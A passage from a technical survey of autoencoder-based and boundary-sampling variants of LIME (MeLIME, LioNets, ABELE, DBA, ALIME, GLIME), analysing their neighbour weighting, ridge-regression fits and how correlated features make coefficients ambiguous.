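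Botari and colleagues draw neighbours in batches, refit the surrogate to all the neighbours so far after each batch, and stop when the coefficients and the fitting error settle. The coefficients count as settled when their average absolute change falls below a tolerance, but this change understates the remaining sampling error. If coefficients fitted to one batch have a standard deviation *s* between batches, the combined estimate after *n* batches has an error of roughly s/√n, while one more batch changes it by only about s/n. At 100 batches, the error is therefore about ten times the change that the rule measures.

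### Weights

MeLIME's procedure gives all neighbours equal weight and relies on *r* to keep them local. The 2019 version of LioNets also fits its surrogate to unweighted neighbours. VAE-LIME and the later version of LioNets weight each neighbour by its distance from the instance in latent space.

VAE-LIME's weight is 1 minus the Gower distance, which for numerical features is the average absolute difference after dividing each feature by its range *Rⱼ*:

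$$w_i = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{|z_{ij} - E(x)_j|}{R_j}$$

This weight makes little difference when the codes come from a normal distribution. With 1,000 draws, the range in each dimension is about 6.5σ and the average absolute deviation is 0.8σ. If *Rⱼ* is the range of the draws themselves, the typical weight is therefore about 0.88, and a neighbour at the edge in every dimension still has a weight of about 0.5. These figures don't depend on σ. By comparison, LIME's Gaussian kernel gives a neighbour at twice the kernel's width a weight of 0.02.

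VAE-LIME's weights are more uniform than LIME's mostly because of the weighting formula and the way Schockaert and colleagues draw the codes, though they take the uniformity as evidence of stable sampling. The locality of VAE-LIME's explanations, which fitted their furnace model more closely than LIME's did, therefore depends almost entirely on the spreads the user chose.

LioNets reduces the weights much faster. For a neighbour at latent distance *d*, Mollas and colleagues use

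$$w = \log(n)\; e^{-d\,\log(n)/2} = \log(n)\; n^{-d/2}$$

where *n* is the number of values in the code, or 100 if that is larger. With natural logarithms and up to 100 values, the weight is proportional to 10⁻ᵈ, so it falls tenfold with each unit of distance. With 500 values it halves every 0.22 units. The factor log(n) in front doesn't affect the neighbours' relative weights. In ridge regression, it has the same effect as dividing the penalty on large coefficients by log(n).

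The formula uses the raw distance, which depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying the weights and biases that feed into the penultimate layer by ten would make that layer's values ten times larger, and dividing the output layer's weights by ten would keep the predictions the same. With a decoder adjusted to match, the noise rule would also produce the same neighbours, but every latent distance would be ten times larger. For the 500-value code, a neighbour's weight could fall from half the maximum to about a thousandth of it. Dividing each value by its standard deviation before measuring the distance would prevent this.

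### Rejecting implausible codes

Adding noise to a code can move it into a region where the decoder's output makes no sense. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents ABELE, a method that filters out such codes. ABELE explains image classifiers with an adversarial autoencoder, which has a discriminator network as well as an encoder and decoder.

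The discriminator takes a code and returns a number between 0 and 1. It learns to distinguish codes of real images from random samples of a chosen distribution, such as a standard normal, while the encoder is trained to make the two harder to tell apart. This serves a similar purpose to the KL term in a VAE.

Before ABELE decodes a latent code into a neighbour, the discriminator scores the code. ABELE decodes codes that score at least 0.5 and discards the rest. Guidotti and colleagues note that a user can raise the threshold to admit only more reliable codes, or lower it to speed up generation.

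It is less clear what the score means once training has gone well. If *p* is the density of the chosen distribution and *q* is the density of the encoded images, the ideal discriminator returns

$$\frac{p(z)}{p(z) + q(z)}$$

for a code *z*. If the encoder has matched the chosen distribution perfectly, *p* and *q* are equal and every code scores 0.5, so the filter can't separate good codes from bad ones. If the match is imperfect, scores above 0.5 belong to codes that are more common in the chosen distribution than among real images. The filter could then reject codes from regions crowded with real images and keep codes from sparser ones. In practice, discriminators are not ideal, and this one may still catch codes that lie far from everything it saw in training. Measuring how often rejected codes decode to bad images would show whether it does.

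The filter also can't detect a weak decoder, because it examines only the code. The autoencoder's root mean square error on test images of handwritten digits was 43.6 per pixel, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Guidotti and colleagues also require the neighbourhood to contain images from both sides of the classifier's decision boundary. They generate the codes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly scores a population of candidates and forms new ones from the best. Their surrogate is a decision tree fitted to the codes rather than a linear model. Their method, ABELE, uses the tree's rules to produce example images of the same class and of other classes. For the saliency map, it subtracts each same-class example from the instance and takes the median difference at every pixel.

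### Sampling at the decision boundary

The surrogate can learn what separates the two classes only if the neighbourhood contains both. Suppose the hospital's system reports a disorder whenever the network's probability exceeds 0.5, which on the haemoglobin curve means below 9.5 and above 18.5. The patient at 10 is just inside the healthy range. Neighbours between 9.6 and 10.4 all get the same class, so a surrogate fitted to their classes would learn nothing. Neighbours drawn from the whole population would span both boundaries. But a lower value leads to a diagnosis at one boundary and a higher value at the other, so a single line would fit neither.

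According to Laugel and colleagues, features with a global influence can hide those with a local influence. In a decision tree, for example, features near the root affect most predictions, while those near the leaves matter only in small regions. A sample that covers the whole dataset gives more weight to the global features, even when local ones decide the prediction being explained.

Their remedy, LocalSurrogate, first looks for the nearest point of the other class. It generates points inside a sphere around the instance and enlarges the sphere until some of them get a different prediction. It then draws the training points for the surrogate uniformly from a second sphere, centred on the nearest such point. For the patient, these training points would have haemoglobin values both above and below 9.5.

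Laugel and colleagues evaluated the surrogates in a small region around the instance. LocalSurrogate draws its sample around the boundary point instead, so the test didn't favour it. On datasets about cancer, news articles and tennis, narrowing LIME's kernel changed the surrogate's agreement with the classifier by at most 0.03, and slightly reduced it on the tennis data. LocalSurrogate raised agreement by 0.10 to 0.15 over standard LIME, to 0.96 on the cancer data, 0.79 on the news articles and 0.98 on the tennis data.

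Filling a sphere with points becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues designed DBA to search along lines. For images, it does this in a VAE's latent space.

1. Encode the instance as z₀ and find the *k* nearest training examples from the opposite class.
2. On the straight line from z₀ to each example's code, test the midpoint by decoding it and classifying the result. Keep the half whose ends have different classes, and repeat until the remaining segment is very short.
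3. Of the *k* boundary points found in this way, take the one closest to z₀ and call it z_b.

Halving the search interval ten times locates a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length, whatever the dimension of the latent space. If a line crosses the boundary more than once, the search may not find the nearest crossing. The nearest point on the boundary may also not lie on any of the lines searched.

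The sample around z_b varies in directions that have a meaning for the user. For every annotated attribute, such as "smiling", Vlassopoulos and colleagues train a logistic regression to predict the attribute from the code. Its coefficient vector θⱼ points in the direction that makes the attribute more likely. For *p* attributes, they place 2p corner points at z_b ± αθⱼ and average these with random weights that sum to 1. Each sampled code then has the form

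$$z = z_b + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{p} (w_{j}^{+} - w_{j}^{-})\,\theta_j, \qquad \alpha = r\,\lVert z_b - z_0 \rVert$$

where w⁺ⱼ and w⁻ⱼ are the weights of the two corners for attribute *j*. The two weights partly cancel, so the samples stay much closer to z_b than the corners do. With the five flower attributes, the typical shift in each attribute's direction is 0.13 times αθⱼ, and with the nine attributes used for faces it is 0.08 times.

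DBA tries 28 values of *r* between 0.1 and 10. For each one, it fits a surrogate, moves from the instance in the direction given by the surrogate's coefficients, and measures how far it moves before the class changes. It keeps the value of *r* that gives the shortest distance.

The method requires many queries to the decoder and classifier. For the flowers, Vlassopoulos and colleagues set *k* to 1,000, about half the training flowers in the opposite class, and drew 500 samples. At ten halvings per line, the search needs about 10,000 queries. Testing every value of *r* needs another 14,000, because the samples move each time *r* changes. LIME uses 5,000 by default.

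One experiment compared DBA with a version that has the same VAE and attributes but samples as LIME does, to see whether the boundary sampling helped. For 50 flowers, the average latent distance to the boundary in the direction of the explanation was 0.6 with DBA and 1.0 with LIME's sampling. For 30 faces, the distances were 2.0 and 2.1. The comparison favours DBA because its *r* was tuned to minimise this same distance. The difference for flowers is still sizeable, but the one for faces is too small to show much.

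LIME and DBA both sampled the two classes about equally. On average, 47.7% of LIME's flowers belonged to the first class, against 50.2% of DBA's. But DBA drew its flowers from a different part of the boundary. The boundary in this experiment consisted of two planes with different slopes, so a broad sample would mix their effects.

Sampling at the boundary also affects what the coefficients mean. They show which changes would most quickly alter the decision. A patient with a probability of 0.05 may be far from the boundary, and the features that matter at the boundary may have little effect on the probability at the patient's own values.

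### ALIME: selecting Gaussian samples by their codes

ALIME does not use the decoder. Shankaranarayana and Runje designed it to produce explanations that change less between runs. A larger sample would achieve this, but they argue that it would make the surrogate less faithful to the network near the instance. They therefore generate a large pool of points in advance and use only those near each instance.

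The method trains a denoising autoencoder on the standardised data, then draws a pool of *m* rows from a Gaussian distribution in the input space and encodes them all. To explain a patient's prediction, it encodes the patient's row, measures its latent distance *d* to every row in the pool, keeps the *n* closest and weights each by e⁻ᵈ. A ridge regression on these weighted rows gives the coefficients. Using the same pool for all patients saves time, and a second run on that pool returns the same explanation.

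The pseudocode doesn't match this description. It encodes the Gaussian rows but then collects the *n* closest points from the training set, and it computes each weight as the exponential of minus the point itself instead of minus its distance. The first discrepancy is probably a misprint, because the prose and the account of the experiments refer to generated points throughout, and encoding the Gaussian rows would serve no purpose if the points came from the training set. If the program did use training points, the discrepancy would matter a great deal, because Shankaranarayana and Runje reject training points as neighbours, and stability across runs would be trivial with a fixed training set.

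More seriously, closeness between codes doesn't guarantee realism. In the two-measurement example, the code records only the position along the line where haematocrit is three times haemoglobin. An encoder trained to remove noise would map a row off the line to the nearest position on it, in standardised units. A row with haemoglobin 8.5 and haematocrit 34.5, where the ratio is about four, would get the same code as the patient with 10 and 30. ALIME would therefore give it a weight of 1, while a realistic row with 10.5 and 31.5 would get only 0.62 because its position along the line is slightly different.

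In this example, ALIME restricts how much the rows vary along the line but not across it, so most of the remaining variation is in the direction in which real patients hardly differ. The decoder that ALIME trains could identify such rows by their large reconstruction error. For example, it would return 10 and 30 for the row with 8.5 and 34.5. ALIME could then discard these rows, but it uses only the encoder after training.

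Independent sampling also leaves few rows near unusual patients. Of 10,000 Gaussian rows, only about five would lie within 0.5 standardised units of this patient. If *n* is 500, nearly all the selected rows would be closer to the average than the patient is. The fixed distance threshold mentioned in the prose would exclude these distant rows but leave too few to fit twelve coefficients.

Shankaranarayana and Runje tested the method on three medical datasets from the public UCI repository. They used 70% of each dataset for training. The network had one hidden layer of 30 units.

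| Dataset | Patients | Features | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 11 | 0.95 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Liver disease | 583 | 11 | 0.83 |

The ALIME paper measures local fidelity by the surrogate's R² on the generated points and its squared error at the instance, both averaged over the test patients. To measure stability, it explains one randomly chosen patient ten times and compares the standard deviation of each coefficient, both as is and divided by the coefficient's mean. It also varies the number of points used to fit the surrogate. ALIME does better than LIME on all these measures and datasets, though the paper shows the results only as graphs.

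The squared error at the instance is the more convincing of the two fidelity measures because it evaluates both methods at the same point. A higher R² is partly to be expected when a method keeps only the nearest points, since a smooth function is closer to linear in a smaller region.

The stability result is weaker. It covers one patient per dataset, and Shankaranarayana and Runje took the absolute values of the coefficients before computing their spread. A coefficient that alternated between 0.1 and −0.1 would have a standard deviation of zero and appear stable, even though the feature's estimated effect changed sign from run to run. Both methods also drew new points for each of the ten runs, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of a fixed pool. Reusing one pool makes repeated explanations identical, but a different pool could still give different ones.

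### How close the neighbours are

Mollas and colleagues used the distances for the hate-speech comment in the previous section to argue that latent sampling produces closer neighbours. They also measured the Euclidean distances for one text message. Each LIME neighbour differed from the original in one value of the input, and each LioNets neighbour differed in one value of the code.

| Neighbours | Hate speech, latent space | Hate speech, input space | Text message, latent space | Text message, input space |
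|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| LioNets | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.79 |

Each method's neighbours are closer to the original instance in the space where the method generates them. Mollas and colleagues conclude that LioNets guarantees better adjacency because the penultimate layer determines the prediction.

However, the LioNets distances in latent space depend largely on the multipliers. Multiplying a value by 0, ¼, ½, 2 and 4 changes it by 1.25 times its own size on average. If the distance of 0.22 is an average over all the neighbours, the values in the comment's code have an average size of about 0.17. Multipliers of 0.9 and 1.1 would have reduced the distance to 0.02 without improving the explanation.

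The latent distances for the two methods are also calculated from different kinds of codes. For LIME, Mollas and colleagues used the codes the network computed from the neighbours, while for LioNets they used the altered codes before decoding. But the LioNets surrogate learns from the network's predictions on the decoded neighbours, and the network computes a new code for each of those. This new code, E(D(z′)), equals z′ only if the encoder exactly recovers z′ from the decoded neighbour. With an imperfect decoder, the new code could be much further than 0.22 from the original instance's code.

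The distance from E(x) to E(D(z′)) would be comparable with LIME's 0.94. It requires no extra queries, because the network already computes E(D(z′)) when making its prediction. The later version of LioNets could also use this distance in its weights, so that a neighbour displaced by the decoder counts less.

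## Fitting the linear model and reading its coefficients

Once the network has scored the neighbours, the program fits the surrogate g(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d to the scores. LIME, LioNets and ALIME all use ridge regression, which picks the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \beta^\top x_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of neighbour *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients.

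### The ridge solution

The penalty normally leaves out the intercept β₀, so the program can subtract the weighted average of each feature and of the output before it fits anything. If *X* holds the centred neighbours, one per row, *y* holds the centred outputs, and *W* is a diagonal matrix of the weights, the solution is

$$\beta = (X^\top W X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top W y$$

The vector XᵀWy measures how strongly each feature varies with the output. The diagonal of XᵀWX measures how much each feature varies among the neighbours, and the other entries measure how much pairs of features vary together. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for that shared variation, so haematocrit's coefficient excludes changes in the output that haemoglobin already accounts for. The term λI adds λ to every diagonal entry, so the inverse exists even when some features are perfectly correlated.

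With a single feature, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares slope by S/(S + λ), where S is the weighted sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean. Suppose 100 neighbours, each with weight 1, have haemoglobin values with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then S = 9, and with λ = 1 a slope of −0.16 shrinks to −0.144. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) explains that the penalty has the same effect as adding made-up observations whose output is zero.

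The shrinkage is strongest for features that vary little. In the 2019 version of LioNets, Mollas and colleagues used scikit-learn's ridge regression with its default settings, so λ was 1. Suppose a word's TF-IDF value has a standard deviation of 0.02 across 2,500 neighbours. Then S = 1 and the penalty halves the word's coefficient. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficient would shrink by only 4%. The first word would look less influential than it is, only because the decoder seldom changed it. In 2021 Mollas and colleagues replaced the default settings with a grid search.

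### Coefficients, contributions and units

A coefficient is how much the surrogate's output changes when a feature increases by one unit. The 2019 LioNets charts instead show the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value in the instance. In a linear model, this product is exactly the feature's contribution to the output, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*.

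The tangent to the haemoglobin curve at the patient's value is 2.02 − 0.16h. The coefficient is −0.16 and the contribution is −0.16 × 10 = −1.6. Adding the intercept of 2.02 gives the prediction of 0.42. But the contribution of −1.6 is relative to someone with no haemoglobin. Relative to the average of 14, the contribution is −0.16 × (10 − 14) = +0.64. So the same fit can give haemoglobin a negative or positive contribution, depending on the reference value.

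For TF-IDF values, zero is a sensible reference because it means the word is absent. The values are never negative, so the contribution has the same sign as the coefficient. An absent word contributes nothing, however large its coefficient, so a user who wants to know what adding the word would do needs the coefficient itself.

For the jet engines, Mollas and colleagues plot the coefficient, the reading and their product for each of a sensor's 50 time steps. They also average the 50 coefficients to summarise the sensor. This average could be zero if early readings raise the output and late readings lower it, so the standard deviation and extremes they show beside it are worth checking.

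Coefficients also depend on units. If haemoglobin is measured in grams per litre, the patient's value is 100 and the coefficient is −0.016, a tenth of its former size, though the network hasn't changed. Haemoglobin would therefore fall in a ranking of raw coefficients. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that every coefficient gives the effect of a typical change. That change is typical among patients if the standard deviation comes from the training data, or typical among the neighbours the decoder generates if it comes from them.

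### What the neighbours leave undetermined

Decoded neighbours keep the correlations in the data, which is the reason for using them. The same property makes it hard to attribute the prediction to individual features. Let *J* be the decoder's Jacobian at the instance's code, a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns whose entries give the rate at which each decoded feature changes with each value of the code. If the decoder is close to linear near *z*, adding noise εᵢ to the code gives the neighbour

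$$x_i = D(z + \varepsilon_i) \approx D(z) + J\varepsilon_i$$

Every neighbour therefore differs from D(z) by a combination of the columns of *J*. If the network is also close to linear there, with gradient ∇f, its output changes by ∇fᵀJεᵢ, while the surrogate's output changes by βᵀJεᵢ. The two agree for every possible εᵢ exactly when

$$J^\top \beta = J^\top \nabla f$$

This is a system of *k* equations in *d* unknowns. When the code is shorter than the input, infinitely many coefficient vectors satisfy it, and all fit the neighbours perfectly. For the spam network, with 1,000 inputs and a 500-value code, at least 500 directions in coefficient space would be undetermined.

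Ridge regression chooses among these vectors by their length. Assume that *J* has full rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, and let *S* be the matrix Σwᵢεᵢεᵢᵀ for noise centred on zero. Substituting into the ridge solution and rearranging gives

$$\beta_\lambda = J\,(J^\top J + \lambda S^{-1})^{-1} J^\top \nabla f \;\longrightarrow\; J\,(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla f \quad \text{as } \lambda \to 0$$

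The limit is the shortest vector that fits, consistent with a general property of ridge regression that *Ridge interpolators in correlated factor regression models* (2024) describes as well known. It is the projection of the network's gradient onto the directions in which the decoder's output can move. The noise distribution and the neighbours' weights enter only through *S*, so they do not affect the coefficients in this limit. Reconstruction error does affect them, because the gradient is taken at D(z), not at the instance.

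Take a network with two inputs that computes f = 3x₁, and a decoder whose outputs all lie on the line x₂ = x₁. Then J = (1, 1)ᵀ, JᵀJ = 2 and Jᵀ∇f = 3, so

$$\beta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = \begin{pmatrix}1.5\\1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The surrogate gives both features the same coefficient, 1.5, with R² = 1, although the network doesn't use x₂. The true coefficients (3, 0) fit equally well, but their squares add up to 9, compared with 4.5 for the surrogate's. Networks that compute 3x₂ or 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ would produce the same explanation. Adding neighbours or using a decision tree wouldn't help, because the two features are identical in every row. Lasso regression, which penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, doesn't favour (3, 0) over (0, 3) or any split in between, because the absolute values add up to 3 in each case.

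The projection can also hide a feature's influence completely. If the network computes x₁ − x₂, its gradient is perpendicular to the line x₁ = x₂, where the neighbours lie. The output is zero for every neighbour and both coefficients are zero, even though changing either feature alone would change the output.

The units of blood measurements determine how the fit divides credit between them. Suppose that the network uses haemoglobin alone, with a slope of −0.16, and that the decoder keeps haematocrit at three times haemoglobin. Then J = (1, 3)ᵀ, and the coefficients are −0.016 for haemoglobin and −0.048 for haematocrit. The contributions are −0.16 and −1.44, so haematocrit gets 90% of the total even though the network ignores it. If the program standardises both measurements first, each gets half. A change of units therefore alters both the coefficients and the contributions, whereas in an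 ordinary regression with enough independent variation it alters only the coefficients.

Anders and colleagues use the same projection deliberately. In their example, a bank's classifier has weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds taxes as a feature, always equal to 0.4 times income. It can then add any multiple of (0.4 × income − taxes) to the classifier's score without changing any decision, because that quantity is zero for every applicant. With a multiple of 1,000, the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible.

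A linear surrogate fitted to neighbours that obey the tax rule would have coefficients of about 0.9, 0.09 and 0.03 for both versions of the score. It would reveal the reliance on gender, but it would also give taxes a small coefficient for the original classifier, whose true weight on taxes is zero.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a real network's gradient such a projection keeps. The images were digits generated by a VAE's decoder, so the 10 directions, out of 1,024, in which the data could vary were known exactly. On average, the projected gradient was 0.31 times as long as the full one, compared with about 0.10 for a random vector. A ratio of 0.31 means that the projection discards about 90% of the squared length. For a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, the ratio was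 0.68.

Bordt and colleagues regard the discarded part as noise, and people who compared the two parts agreed. They judged the part along the data to be more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the discarded part. But Bordt and colleagues also observe that even a random vector in those 10 directions looks structured. Coefficients fitted to decoded images can therefore form a convincing picture whatever the network does.

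### Curvature, noise and the penalty

A real decoder isn't exactly linear, so the neighbours lie on a curved surface and vary slightly in other directions too. Suppose the code *t* decodes to x₁ = t and x₂ = t + 0.5t². The features are no longer identical, so least squares without a penalty recovers the coefficients (3, 0) for f = 3x₁. But the curvature distinguishes the features only weakly. With 1,000 neighbours and a standard deviation of 0.1 in *t*, a penalty of λ = 1 brings the coefficients back to (1.46, 1.39).

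Curvature in the network can cancel the benefit of a curved decoder. If f = 3x₁ + x₁², the true slopes at t = 0 are still (3, 0). But the surrogate x₁ + 2x₂ equals 3t + t² for every neighbour, so least squares returns (1, 2) with R² = 1. The x₂ term fits the bend in the network's response to x₁. This way of identifying the right feature works only if the decoder is much more curved than the network over the same region.

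Adding independent noise to the decoded features also separates them. MeLIME's VAE generator does this if it draws each neighbour from the decoder's output distribution, as Botari and colleagues specify in their pseudocode, rather than taking the mean. The table shows the results for f = 3x₁ with 1,000 neighbours spread along x₂ = x₁ with a standard deviation of 1, after adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature.

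| Penalty λ | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 0.14 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.885 |

A moderate penalty mainly shrinks the difference between the two coefficients, because the neighbours vary so little in that direction. Only a very large one also shrinks their sum. As λ rises from 1 to 100, the explanation changes from "almost entirely x₁" to a nearly even split, but R² falls by only 0.006. A grid search that picks λ by quality of fit, as LioNets' search probably does, would therefore choose between these explanations based on tiny differences in fit.

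*Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) gives the coefficients for standardised features and outputs as (C + αI)⁻¹r, where *C* is the matrix of correlations between features, *r* holds each feature's correlation with the output, and α is the penalty per neighbour. For two features with correlation ρ, the penalty multiplies the sum of the coefficients by (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + α) and their difference by (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + α). At ρ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the sum keeps 95% of its size and the difference only 9%.

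The noise that best separates haemoglobin from haematocrit also brings back the impossible blood samples that the decoder was meant to avoid.

### Small weights and repeated runs

Multiplying every neighbour's weight by a constant has the same effect on the fit as dividing λ by that constant. If the weights are tiny, a penalty of ordinary size can dominate the fit. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's instability on images to this problem.

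In each neighbour, LIME greys out a random half of the image's patches on average. With the default kernel width of 0.25, greying out one patch reduces the neighbour's weight to e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. For an image with 20 patches, a typical neighbour has 10 greyed out and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two neighbours in 100,000 have one patch or none greyed out, so a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no such neighbours. With λ = 1, the coefficients are all near zero, and their order depends on which neighbours the program drew.

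Tan and colleagues explained the predictions for 100 photographs ten times each and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches between runs. They used the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 neighbours, so two lists of 20 had about 11 patches in common. When the kernel was narrow, setting all the neighbours' weights to 1 improved stability considerably. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because the narrow kernel gave so few neighbours any noticeable weight that the regression had almost no data.

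Their remedy is to build the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width, and gives all the neighbours equal weight. With unlimited samples, it converges to the same explanation as LIME. GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to the features instead. Tan and colleagues also ran ALIME on photographs with a ready-made image autoencoder, and with 1,024 neighbours they obtained these Jaccard indices:

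| Kernel width σ | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

The 0.998 score is suspect. According to the formula, GLIME-Binomial at σ = 0.25 removes each patch with a probability of about one in nine million, so for an image with 20 patches, all 1,024 neighbours would almost certainly be copies of the original. A regression on identical copies gives the same result every time, but it contains no information about which patch matters. The GLIME-Gauss scores don't have this problem.

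ALIME's weights fall exponentially with distance between codes, so they too can become very small when the samples lie far from the instance. The same can happen in LioNets. With a 500-value code, a neighbour at latent distance 3 has a weight of about 0.0006, so 2,000 such neighbours have a total weight of only about 1.2. The grid search can compensate by choosing a smaller λ. Dividing all the weights by their average before fitting would be simpler, but it wouldn't help if a few neighbours had most of the total weight.

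MeLIME avoids small weights by weighting all neighbours equally, and it adds batches of neighbours until the average change in the coefficients falls below a tolerance. The pseudocode printed by Botari and colleagues reverses this inequality, so it would stop while the changes were still large, but their text makes the intended rule clear.

Because the change is averaged over features, the average can be small while one coefficient is still changing substantially. With twelve blood measurements and a tolerance of 0.01, haemoglobin's coefficient could change by 0.11 in a single batch, and the average would still be within the tolerance if the other eleven did not change. The average also combines coefficients in different units, so the features should be on a common scale here as well.

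If the surrogate is a ridge regression with a fixed λ, the penalty matters less as neighbours accumulate. Ten times as many neighbours have the same effect as a tenth of the penalty. In the noisy-line example with λ = 100, the coefficients start at (1.57, 1.29) with 1,000 neighbours and slowly approach (3, 0). The next batch of 100 changes them by only 0.012 on average, so a tolerance of 0.02 would stop adding neighbours at that point, with almost half the influence still on the wrong feature. Without the noise, the coefficients would settle at (1.5, 1.5) however many batches followed.

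### Fitting attributes instead of inputs

Coefficients for many raw features, such as single pixels, also mean little to people. MeLIME lets the user supply a function that converts each neighbour into more readable features before the fit, such as word counts instead of embeddings. DBA fits its surrogate to attributes that people have annotated.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues compute each attribute's probability for every sampled code, using the logistic regression they trained for that attribute, and standardise the probabilities over the sample. They then fit a logistic regression without a penalty to predict the class the network assigns from these standardised probabilities. Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of the class when the attribute's probability rises by one standard deviation within the sample.

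This largely removes the excess of unknowns. Nine attributes need only nine coefficients, and DBA varies the code along each attribute's direction. As long as those directions are independent, no attribute duplicates another across the whole sample, so the data determine all nine coefficients. However, if a plane separates the two classes in the sample perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, and the coefficients grow until the program stops. Only their relative sizes may still be informative.

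For the network that recognises smiling women, the average coefficients gave weight to the attributes "male" and "smile", as they should. They also gave weight to "open mouth" and "blurry", which Vlassopoulos and colleagues interpret as improper sensitivities of the network. The finding about blur shows the advantage of attributes over highlighted groups of pixels, which could not express it.

However, the names of the attributes can be misleading. Vlassopoulos and colleagues give the example of annotated photographs in which all the men have short hair and all the women have long hair. The direction learned for "male" would then include hair length. If the network relied on hair length alone, the surrogate would make it look as if the network relied on sex. The line x₂ = x₁ posed the same problem, but here hair length has no coefficient of its own, so the user has no hint that it might be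 responsible.

Partial entanglement also makes the coefficients unreliable. In an ordinary regression without a penalty, a correlation of 0.95 between two features makes the variance of their coefficients about ten times as large as if they were uncorrelated, and logistic regression behaves similarly. The coefficient for "open mouth" may also be misleading, because people often open their mouths when they smile and the code gives an imperfect estimate of "smile". The estimate of "open mouth" can therefore supply information about smiling that the "smile" estimate missed, and it would then get a positive coefficient even if the network responded only to smiles. Comparing the network's outputs on photographs of people smiling with open and closed mouths would help show whether it responds to open mouths themselves.

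## Generating neighbours for text

A word cannot be changed by a small amount the way a haemoglobin value can, so a program has to make neighbours of a sentence by removing, replacing or adding whole words. LIME only removes them, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still describes deletion as the usual way to apply LIME to text.

### The limits of deletion

Deleting words from a sentence of six different words can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 distinct inputs, counting the intact sentence and the empty one. As Mollas and colleagues pointed out in 2019, LIME still draws 5,000 neighbours, so each input appears about 78 times on average. The copies add no information, because the network returns the same output for each.

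The 64 outputs for a six-word sentence are more than enough to fit the surrogate, which has seven coefficients including the intercept. A program could query all 64 variants once and get the same explanation on every run. None of the variants contains a new word, which is a more serious restriction than their small number. LIME can show that "bland" matters in "the desserts were very bland", but not that replacing it with "good" would have changed the decision.

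Deletion also breaks grammar. The same sentence can become "the were very", which is as unlike the training data of a network trained on whole sentences as an impossible blood sample is unlike the training data of the hospital's network. Broken grammar doesn't affect a network that only counts words, though the remaining words may still be an unusual combination. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) avoids the problem in longer texts by applying LIME to whole sentences. The remaining sentences stay grammatical, but the explanation can't single out a word within a sentence.

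### A message as word frequencies

LioNets can generate neighbours that contain new words because it changes the network's encoding of the text instead of the text itself. Mollas and colleagues explain the prediction for one message that begins "congrat treat pend am not on mail" after its words are reduced to their stems. The message has 19 words, 17 of them different.

At most 17 of the message's 1,000 TF-IDF values are above zero. The decoder turns each altered code into another list of 1,000 values. This list gives every vocabulary word a weight but no position, which is probably why Mollas and colleagues print decoded messages with the words in alphabetical order. A neighbour generated this way can be realistic only in that its words tend to occur together.

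Changing one value of the code can alter many of these weights, so some neighbours contain words that the message lacked. With deletion, an absent word's value is zero in every neighbour, so ridge regression leaves its coefficient at zero. When the decoder gives an absent word such as "teach" different weights in different neighbours, the surrogate can relate those weights to the network's spam probability and give the word a nonzero coefficient. Mollas and colleagues list the absent words with the largest positive and negative coefficients and call them counterfactual words. The neighbours still can't determine all 1,000 coefficients, so the coefficient for "teach" may reflect the effect of a word that tends to accompany it.

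To check the suggestions, Mollas and colleagues added two of the words to the message. "Teach" raised the spam probability from 10.27% to 10.29%, and "this" lowered it to 10.23%. Both changes were in the direction the coefficients indicated, but they were tiny. If the threshold for spam is 50%, reaching it would take about 2,000 additions as effective as "teach".

The change may come from rescaling rather than from "teach" itself. If the TF-IDF vectors have unit length, adding a word shrinks all the other values. With 17 equally weighted words, each has a value of 0.243. An eighteenth would lower them all to 0.236, a fall of nearly 3%, which could account for a shift of 0.02 percentage points.

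The coefficient also applies only to this message. In another message, which begins "teach me app da", Mollas and colleagues found that "teach" had the strongest influence towards the legitimate class.

### A comment as word embeddings

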